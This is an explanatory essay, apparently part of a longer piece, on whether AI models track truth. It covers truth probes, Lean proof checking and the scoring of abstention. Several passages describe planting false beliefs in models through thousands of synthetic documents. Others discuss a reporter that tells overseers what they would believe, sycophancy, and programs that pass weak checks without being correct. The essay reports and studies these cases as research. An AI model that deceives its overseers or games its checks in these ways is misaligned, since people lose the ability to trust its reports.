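In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he hoped a model could overcome errors in its training text because all true things are connected, whereas "lies are kind of disconnected". Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines what this hope requires. True statements have to be consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another, and they have to support one another, so that some follow from others.

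Queloz illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains exactly one x. The x isn't in the first or third row, or in the right-hand square of the middle row. Someone missing the statement "The x is not in the right-hand column" could work it out from the others. If all truths were connected like this, a model could fill gaps in its training text by inference.

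Queloz accepts that falsehoods can also support one another. Conspiring witnesses can tell a detective a coherent story, but it will probably conflict with something the detective has established independently. Developers could likewise give extra weight to trustworthy sources when two bodies of statements are equally coherent. This is a sensible way to choose between Russell's two histories, but it relies on the trustworthiness of sources as well as coherence.

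Queloz's main concern is ethics. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think that there are several separate values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. If a friend asks for an opinion on her dreadful novel, kindness may require praise that truthfulness forbids. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. But pluralists think that two conflicting ethical claims can both be right, so a conflict doesn't show which part of a model's training text needs correcting. Queloz concludes that people should rely on models less for practical decisions than for facts.

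Utilitarians and many followers of Kant would reject the premise, because they think that ethical conflicts can always be resolved. One could also reply that "Kindness counts in favour of praise" and "Truthfulness counts against it" don't contradict each other. But Queloz's argument still has force on this weaker reading, because a model that accepts both claims can't derive from them which consideration matters more in this case. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead blames the design of current AI systems. On this view, they are poor at exploiting systematic connections in any subject, and ethics only makes the problem visible.

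The co-occurrence mechanism works if writers who are right about one thing are more often right about the next, even when the truths don't imply one another. In ethics, the same mechanism would group claims that the same people endorse, so the signal might follow a moral outlook rather than ethical truth. The probes of Ying and colleagues can't show which it follows, because their ethical labels reflected what most people would approve of.

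### Implanting false facts

Researchers can test more directly whether the signal follows the text by training a model on false text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

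After this training, a standard truth probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, although the researchers had trained the probe on other subjects. The model also used the claims in related tasks and often defended them when another model argued against them. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

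*Believe It or Not* describes a version in which every document began with a warning that it was written to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened the implanted belief only for the most blatantly false claims.

A persuasive instruction could also reverse the standard probe's classification of many claims, without extra training. But a model that had received only an instruction often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what is true according to the text the model was given, which can differ from what the model would maintain when challenged.

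Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction that distinguished the false from the true. The resulting probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training text ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because one of the probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

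Training a model on a false claim can also weaken a probe's ability to separate unrelated truths from falsehoods. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that a probe on Llama 3 8B initially gave obvious truths an average probability of 0.90 and obvious falsehoods 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on one of three false claims, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on conversations about travel bookings left it at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the only cause. The test used only 40 statements.

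In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model that would accept any claim placed between special tags in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in tags before each document. Given new claims and simple questions about them, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning the tags 9 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent after training on 10,000 claims.

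The researchers then used a method that translates internal states into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up relatively often. In the trained model, those words came up about as rarely as they did for true claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further by rewarding it for not mentioning the tags. They warn that this makes the behavioural results harder to trust, because the reward closely matched their main measure of belief.

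The experiments show that the internal signal can follow false text. But a person who learned to bake from forged cookbooks would also believe that 450°F is the right baking temperature, and nobody would conclude that she lacked the concept of truth. Beliefs should change with the evidence, and text is nearly all the evidence these models have.

The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. Training on thousands of documents did not fully implant the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, perhaps because the claim conflicts with so much else the model has learned, as Amodei's idea of a web would suggest. A simpler explanation is that the original training text mentions the inverse square law very often. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by trying to implant a false claim that few texts mention but that conflicts with many well-known facts.

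### A report or a simulation

Knowing what a model represents is most useful when the model has information that people lack. This is also when a signal that follows truth would differ from one that follows what people say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen if the system carries out a plan and what the security camera will show. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

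People train the reporter on simple plans, where they can tell what happened. Later, the system considers a complicated plan in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, so that the picture still shows a diamond. Training could have produced either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms and answers "No".
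- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers "Yes".

Under the simple plans, the two reporters give the same answers on the training data, so the data give no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. A truth probe trained on human labels has the same problem, because it may have found either what the model represents as true or what the model represents people as believing.

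One possible remedy is to reward something that only the translator does. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A pure human simulator's answers should vary less because they depend only on what the camera shows. But a reporter could also get the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video, without reporting anything about the diamond.

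Removing human labels doesn't solve the problem either. When Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinions to the prompts, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues found those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will also be hard for later label-free methods to distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Some evidence suggests that models represent more than opinions. Suppose a thief in a story empties a safe while its owner is abroad. To predict what happens when the owner opens it, a model has to track both what is in the safe and what she believes is in it. Steele and colleagues found that models represent these separately. But the narrator supplies the facts in a story, so what the model represents as reality could still be the narrator's point of view.

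A better test would use questions that experts got wrong. For example, researchers could train a probe on settled chemistry and apply it to claims that chemists accepted when the model was trained but have since abandoned. If the probe marked those claims as false, the model couldn't just be representing what chemists believed. If it marked them as true, we would learn much less, because the model may have had no evidence against them.

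### Whether one signal would count against deflationism

If researchers found a single signal that followed truth across many subjects, it might seem to refute the deflationist view that truths share no property that makes them true, because the signal might be tracking such a property.

This resembles an older argument from successful action. People with true beliefs are generally better at getting what they want. A property that explains so much success, critics say, must be a substantial one. As with Mary's party, deflationists can explain any particular success without the word "true". They also need to explain why true beliefs help in general, and they can do so by reasoning like this:

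1. Anna wants to get home and believes that she will get home if she crosses the bridge, so she crosses it.
2. Her belief is true if and only if she will get home if she crosses the bridge.
3. So if her belief is true, she gets home.

The same steps work for any belief about how to achieve a goal. Truth appears only in the second line, which is an instance of the T-schema. A critic may still think that listing such cases misses what they have in common. The deflationist will answer that the cases share a pattern of reasoning, and that the word "true" lets us state this pattern for all of them at once.

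A deflationist also needs to explain why one signal covers so many subjects, and the one-layer network suggests an answer. Its signal depends on whether a statement matches what the network has memorized. The statements it marks as true therefore share a relation to the network, but they could still be true for quite different reasons. The signal's response to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" in the experiments of Ying and colleagues fits this explanation, since the sentence matches the books even though Frodo never existed.

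The explanation would be less convincing if a signal stayed accurate on new statements that the model couldn't compare with its memory. A correspondence theorist could then argue that the model had learned to detect whether statements fit the world. But a deflationist could reply that the model had worked out each answer in a different way, perhaps by calculating a sum or by looking at a picture to check a claim about a bridge. On this view, the signal would record only that the model had reached the conclusion that the statement expresses.

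## What lets an AI system's answers follow what is correct

Whether a model's answers track correctness depends largely on how they are connected with the facts. Doing a sum or looking at a picture can provide such a connection, whatever the model's internal signal represents. Suppose a ferry left at noon for years, and a model learned this from old timetables. Last week the company moved the departure to one o'clock. The model's answer, "noon", depended on the facts in one way, since different timetables would have produced a different answer. But it won't change now unless the model gets the new time.

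### Old corrections and new errors

Reynolds builds a theory on this difference. An output has "derivative answerability" if it reflects corrections people made in the past. For example, an editor may have caught a misprint in the timetable before anyone trained a model on it. An output has "live answerability" if a discrepancy that arises now can still affect it.

Learning from text doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are even derivatively answerable to the facts. Propagandists revise their work to make it more persuasive rather than more accurate, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those revisions.

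A system has what Reynolds calls corrective control if it can detect and repair a new error. The system here is the model together with whatever search engine, tools, sensors and human reviewers are working on the task. Reynolds gives five conditions, which the ferry can illustrate:

- **Access:** the change of timetable has some way of reaching the system.
- **Detection:** the system can register that "noon" conflicts with the new timetable.
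- **Independence:** the check doesn't simply repeat the error, as a second copy of the old timetable would.
- **Attribution:** the discrepancy is specific enough to show what needs fixing.
- **Uptake:** the system can change its answer in time to matter.

A system that completely lacks any one of these conditions can't correct the error. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that raises an alarm whenever the readings drift. If the staff ignore every alarm, the system meets the first four conditions but can't correct itself. Corrections can also be short-lived, as when a chatbot accepts that Canberra is the capital of Australia but names Sydney again in the next conversation.

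A checker's independence from the model it checks is easy to overlook because overall accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and two checkers each misjudge 100 answers. The first checker is from the same model family and tends to make the same mistakes, so it accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones. The second, built separately, accepts only 10 wrong answers but rejects 90 right ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the second catches 90 errors and the first only 20, although the second also raises more false alarms.

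The theory predicts that each aid will help with some tasks and leave others much as they were:

| Aid | Where it should help | What it should leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and keeping the most common | Inconsistent reasoning | Errors that most of the samples share |
| Training on people's ratings | Conversational manner | Facts that the raters can't check |
| Searching records | Recent events, quotations and sources | Facts that nobody has recorded |
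| Running code or using a calculator | Sums and programs | Problems for which the system picks the wrong tool |
| Images or sensors | Recognizing objects | Precise measurement |
| Feedback from actions or expert review | Tasks where failure shows quickly | Tasks that experts rarely review |

Reynolds has proposed tests of these predictions but has not yet run them. In one test, a medical system would answer two sets of questions, one that published guidelines can answer and one that depends on a patient's current condition. If the prediction is right, search will mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool will mainly help with the questions about the patient. The prediction would fail if search alone helped equally with both.

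A critic could object that the theory only restates the obvious point that relevant information helps. Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory about information would predict the same result in the medical test. The more elaborate theory is worth having only if it works better for predicting the results of new combinations of aids and tasks, or for choosing which aid to add. For now, it is a reasonable way to organize the question, but there is little evidence for its details.

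None of the five conditions mentions the concept of truth. A heating system with a spare sensor could meet all five when tracking a room's temperature.

### Confidence and the option to decline

A model that can't check an answer may still be able to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model states 80 per cent confidence, it is right about 80 per cent of the time.

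Calibration is worth little without knowledge. Someone who answers true-or-false questions by flipping a coin and always states 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model could satisfy their formal measure of calibration by giving every possible text the same probability.

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots often give definite answers when they are unsure in large part because of how tests are graded. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns none. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

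Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns none. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

For an answer given with confidence p and a threshold of t, the average score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Answering with 90 per cent confidence then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. Answering with 75 per cent confidence earns zero, and with 30 per cent it loses 1.8 points.

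To see the effect on a ranking, suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines to answer the remaining 40. The other guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

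*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the best-known rankings because a separate test of hallucination would do little to change developers' incentives while those rankings reward guessing.

The penalty works as intended only if the model estimates p well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t, notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate its chance of success accurately. If a model estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, then with a threshold of 0.75 it will answer and lose one point per question on average.

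Some newer tests do penalize wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. In its original 2025 version, its main index added a point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. That corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released an updated set of questions in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. The score alone doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Under that formula, a model could score 48 with 48 right answers and 52 refusals out of 100 questions, or with 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones.

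A second figure, the hallucination rate, helps to separate these cases. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon, an unreleased Google model, had the lowest rate in November, 4.2 per cent, among models that got at least 45 per cent of the questions right. The 2025 version of this rate was the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. If that definition still applies, and Carbon got 45 questions in 100 right, it got about 2 wrong and declined or only partly answered about 53.

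So one of the strongest models of late 2026 may rarely give a wrong answer on this test, largely because it declines so many questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because the update removed questions that had become too easy. The company's overall Intelligence Index still rewards guessing, since factual accuracy on the same test counts for 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination for only 5 per cent.

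Artificial Analysis (2026) has also begun to score confidence in an index of models that make decisions and extract facts from documents such as receipts. Each right answer scores above 50 and each wrong one below 50, and the model's confidence moves the score up or down within that half. Another part of the index reorders the options or negates the question, then measures whether the model's probabilities stay consistent.

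A system can be calibrated without the concept of truth. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days when a weather program forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain, the program needs to represent rain and probability, but it does not need the word "true". Deflationists would expect this, because they think the word would add nothing to the forecast.

### Training against answers that a program can check

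A car drives 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour and returns at 60. What was its average speed? Many people answer 45, but the journey took three hours and covered 120 kilometres, so the average was 40. Three kinds of training would treat this question differently:

- Training on prediction rewards "45" whenever the text says 45.
- Training on human ratings rewards "45" if the rater makes the same mistake or finds the explanation convincing.
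- Training against a checker rewards only "40", however few people give that answer.

Reynolds points out that ratings connect a model with facts about what raters like. A sycophantic model can track those facts very accurately, so its fault is that it tracks them instead of what is correct.

A checker that uses an answer key depends on whoever wrote the key, but some checkers don't need one. To test whether 3 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a program can substitute 3 for x and get 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. It can check millions of attempts this way without anyone judging how plausible they sound.

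Training reinforces whatever passes the check, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Suppose they want a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and they test it on (2, 5), (1, 9) and (0, 4). A program that always returns the second number passes all three tests. Training will reinforce it as strongly as a correct program, and a model may learn it instead if it is easier to find. Adding the pair (7, 3) would expose the mistake.

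Checkers can also reject correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* marks short answers by comparing them with a list of accepted forms, so a correct name missing from the list counts as wrong. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

A similar threshold applies in this kind of training. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" earns r, then answering earns more on average than declining only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than r. Setting r too high would teach a model to decline nearly everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models.

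Once training ends, the checker no longer corrects the model's answers. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because 7 + 8 will still be 15. But a ferry timetable can change after training, and no amount of practice on checkable problems will give the model the new times.

Current models' results fit this pattern. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a difficult test split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Both answered 78 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, but they scored 58 and 50 per cent respectively on the knowledge questions. A model can practise reasoning on problems whose answers can be checked and apply the skill to new problems, but it has to learn or look up an arbitrary fact. The knowledge questions may be harder, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

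A program that compares two numbers has no concept of truth. Neither does a pocket calculator, and a model can likewise learn to get sums right without one. Long problems may be different, because it helps to be able to label an earlier line false and work out which later lines depended on it. A model that learned to do this reliably would be using "false" to control its own reasoning, which is better evidence that it can use the word competently than a judgment about someone else's sentence.

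### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument as well as its conclusion. People and AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Whether it accepts a proof doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or who wrote it.

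The largest test so far came in October 2026, when the company Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of these. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof covers about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

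The work exposed many small mistakes in the published record, such as misprints and missing assumptions, and 34 departures from it that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that they found a problem in a published argument and proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians who relied on that argument had a true belief with a faulty justification, whereas the doctor had good evidence for a false diagnosis.

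The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. To conclude that the theorem is true, a mathematician also needs the premises that the axioms are true and that the formal statement expresses what she meant.

The axioms matter because a bad one can make any statement provable. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the same classification theorem in Lean years before anyone had formalized its proof. To leave out proofs, van Doorn added an axiom called "omitted", under which every proposition holds. This was open and sensible, but with that axiom the kernel would also accept a one-line proof that 0 = 1. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" therefore needs to know which axioms the proof used.

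A formal statement can also differ from the intended one in ways that are hard to see. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. In a short Lean version, the theorem becomes the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

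No one could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote "n is at least 3 and less than 3", no number would meet the condition, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's problem.

The classification theorem raises this problem on a large scale. The meaning of its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

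That evidence is good against one kind of error, where the definition of a sporadic group describes some other group by mistake. The real group would then be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and (assuming consistent axioms and a working kernel) no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad, the statement would still be true, only weaker than the theorem that mathematicians care about. That error would show up only if someone compared the definitions with the intended groups.

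Xena also describes cases where the formal result isn't the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. The release also shows why formal checking is useful. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

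The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. Developers have already fixed one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Tarski's theorem implies that even a perfect kernel could not verify every truth of arithmetic.

The kernel only applies rules for manipulating formulas, so it needs no concept of truth. The concept is useful to people who rely on the kernel, because it lets a mathematician endorse everything the kernel has accepted without reading the 43.1 million lines.

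### Looking things up and taking measurements

In retrieval, a system searches for documents and adds them to the text the model is working on. This mainly exposes conflicts between an answer and the written record. It can correct a wrong ferry time, and it is especially useful against invented sources. But a literature search that returned only the flawed proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem wouldn't have exposed the flaw.

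Reynolds expects models without search to reproduce the general style of a field better than its particulars. Such a model may know what a legal citation looks like but not which cases exist, and the resulting errors are common. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A lawyer or the system itself would have exposed these errors by looking up each case in a law library.

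A system can also retrieve a document that doesn't let it check its answer. The index may be out of date. The search may cut off the relevant sentence of a passage, or return a passage that is worded like the question but answers a different one. In each case the system appears to have consulted a source, so a user who sees the link may trust the answer more than she should.

For some questions, running a calculation works better than looking up a document. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. An encyclopedia is unlikely to give the answer, but a one-line program can count the letters.

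Measurement and experiment can expose errors that the whole written record shares. If every handbook gave the wrong melting point for a compound, retrieval would return the same mistake from each of them, but a chemist or robot with a furnace and a thermometer could discover it. Measurement also makes an answer depend on the fact it reports. A laboratory instrument might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" after testing the sample, while a model might produce it because such figures are common in reports of this kind. The sentence is true under the same conditions either way, but if the sample had contained 5 mg, only the instrument's figure would have been different.

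Instruments go wrong too, and a measurement doesn't automatically overrule other evidence. Reynolds imagines an inspector who judges by eye that a platform is level while a calibrated instrument shows a slope. Which one to believe depends on how reliable each has been and whether each has been used to correct the other in the past. Experiments can also settle only some questions. Testing one sample shows how much lead it contains, but not how the lead got there.

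To correct itself using a record or a measurement, a system has to treat claims such as "The ferry leaves at noon" and "The ferry leaves at one" as incompatible. This requires something like the concept of *not*, but arguably no concept of truth. A concept of truth would help a laboratory with a faulty instrument cast doubt on a whole week's results, but a database that recorded the source of every claim could flag the same results without it.

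### Questions without an agreed check

No instrument measures whether a research project was worth doing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They have begun to test systems on long, messy tasks, including research on AI itself. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

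In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

This is probably partly because developers can run a checker millions of times during training, while an expert may need days to review one paper. The results may soon be out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

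The gap is only partly about truth. A paper can consist entirely of true statements and still be worthless because it answers a question nobody had reason to ask. Experts may also reject a paper because they find it unimportant or unoriginal, or because they disagree with its choice of method. Many claims in open-ended work can still be checked, such as its sums, its quotations and whether its code runs, but a system could get all of these right and still produce work that experts reject.

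Developers can substitute other judges, but each has a weakness already known from easier tasks. A second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. Human raters may prefer a confident report to a careful one. Sampling many answers and keeping the most common one will show when a system's answers vary, but it won't correct a consistent bias.

Ethical questions are harder still. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last bed, and one has waited longer but the other is more likely to survive. An AI system can look up how long each has waited and estimate their chances. It can also check its consistency, for instance by swapping the patients' names to see whether its answer changes. Neither step establishes how to weigh waiting time against the chance of survival, and a very unfair rule could pass the consistency test.

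Developers could ask a panel for its verdict on thousands of such cases and train a model to match the majority. The model's answers would then track the panel's verdicts. Whether they also tracked what is correct would depend on whether the panel was right and whether the case had a single right answer, which the value pluralists Queloz discusses would sometimes deny. Someone who thinks moral truth is whatever such a panel would agree on after enough reflection could be more optimistic, but would still have to show that this panel had reflected enough.

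A concept of truth might make a practical difference here. A system with a reliable checker can follow the checker's verdict, but in the hospital case nothing outside the system will reveal a mistake. The system has to treat even a well-supported opinion as possibly wrong, and take disagreement as a reason to re-examine the arguments on both sides. Price's imaginary speakers, who criticize one another only for insincerity or poor evidence, would have no reason to do this. A system with the norm of truth would keep looking, though it might never find an argument that settles who should get the bed.
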